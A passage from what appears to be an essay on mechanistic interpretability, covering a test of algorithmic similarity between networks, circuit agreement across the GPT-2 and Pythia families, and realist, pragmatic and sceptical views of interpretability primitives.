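Sun and Toneva checked the test on networks that determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group but 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test also detected broader similarities between algorithms.

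On the names task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. Researchers might therefore be able to explain a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one, but not to GPT-2.

The test compares models, so it is less useful for choosing among thousands of explanations of a single network. Researchers also need to know which components they can alter safely, and they learn this from the circuit-finding methods whose reliability is in question. Sun and Toneva add that two sorting algorithms may be equivalent at one level of detail but not at another, and they argue that a definition of equivalence that ignores levels gives absurd results.

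### Three views of what a primitive is

These results bear on three views, which make different predictions:

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Realist: primitives are real units of the network | Different seeds, sizes and methods increasingly agree as they improve | Well-trained methods keep disagreeing, even after allowing for different axes and real redundancy |
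| Pragmatic: primitives are useful descriptions at a chosen level of detail | Several lists work, and the best one depends on the purpose | One list is best for every purpose, or no list predicts anything new |
| Sceptical: primitives are products of the method | Random networks and random directions give equally good results, and interventions fail on new inputs | Interventions succeed on new inputs and tasks where random controls fail |

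The sceptical view is hard to defend as a claim about all primitives. Merullo and colleagues used what they knew about inhibition heads from the names task to predict how other heads would change in the colour task. Their prediction was correct, which is unlikely if the inhibition heads were an artefact of the method. But scepticism is a sensible default for an individual feature that has a plausible label, appears in only one dictionary and has passed no causal test.

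The realist view is most convincing for common features and for steps that researchers have found with several kinds of unit, and much less convincing for the many features that appear with only one seed. Peng and colleagues would expect rare features to stabilise in larger dictionaries with suitable settings, but Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds as their dictionaries grew. If agreement still fell with much more data and settings chosen as Peng and colleagues recommend, that would be a serious problem for realism.

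Paulo and Belrose favour the pragmatic view, as do Leask and colleagues, who recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. This amounts to rejecting the argument's first premise, that a catalogue explains only if its entries are real parts. In Simon's building, for example, a room's average temperature isn't a part, but it is still useful for prediction.

However, pragmatists can't deal with the XOR network just by choosing a level of detail, because its rival explanations are all at the same level and serve the same purpose. They can ignore the differences as long as the explanations make the same predictions. When the predictions differ, as they do for the two readings of h₁, pragmatists have to test them against the network's behaviour.

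The level of detail isn't entirely up to the researcher either. If a language model is nearly decomposable, as that building is, some ways of grouping its units will be better than others. A pragmatist and a realist could then end up with much the same catalogue of primitives.
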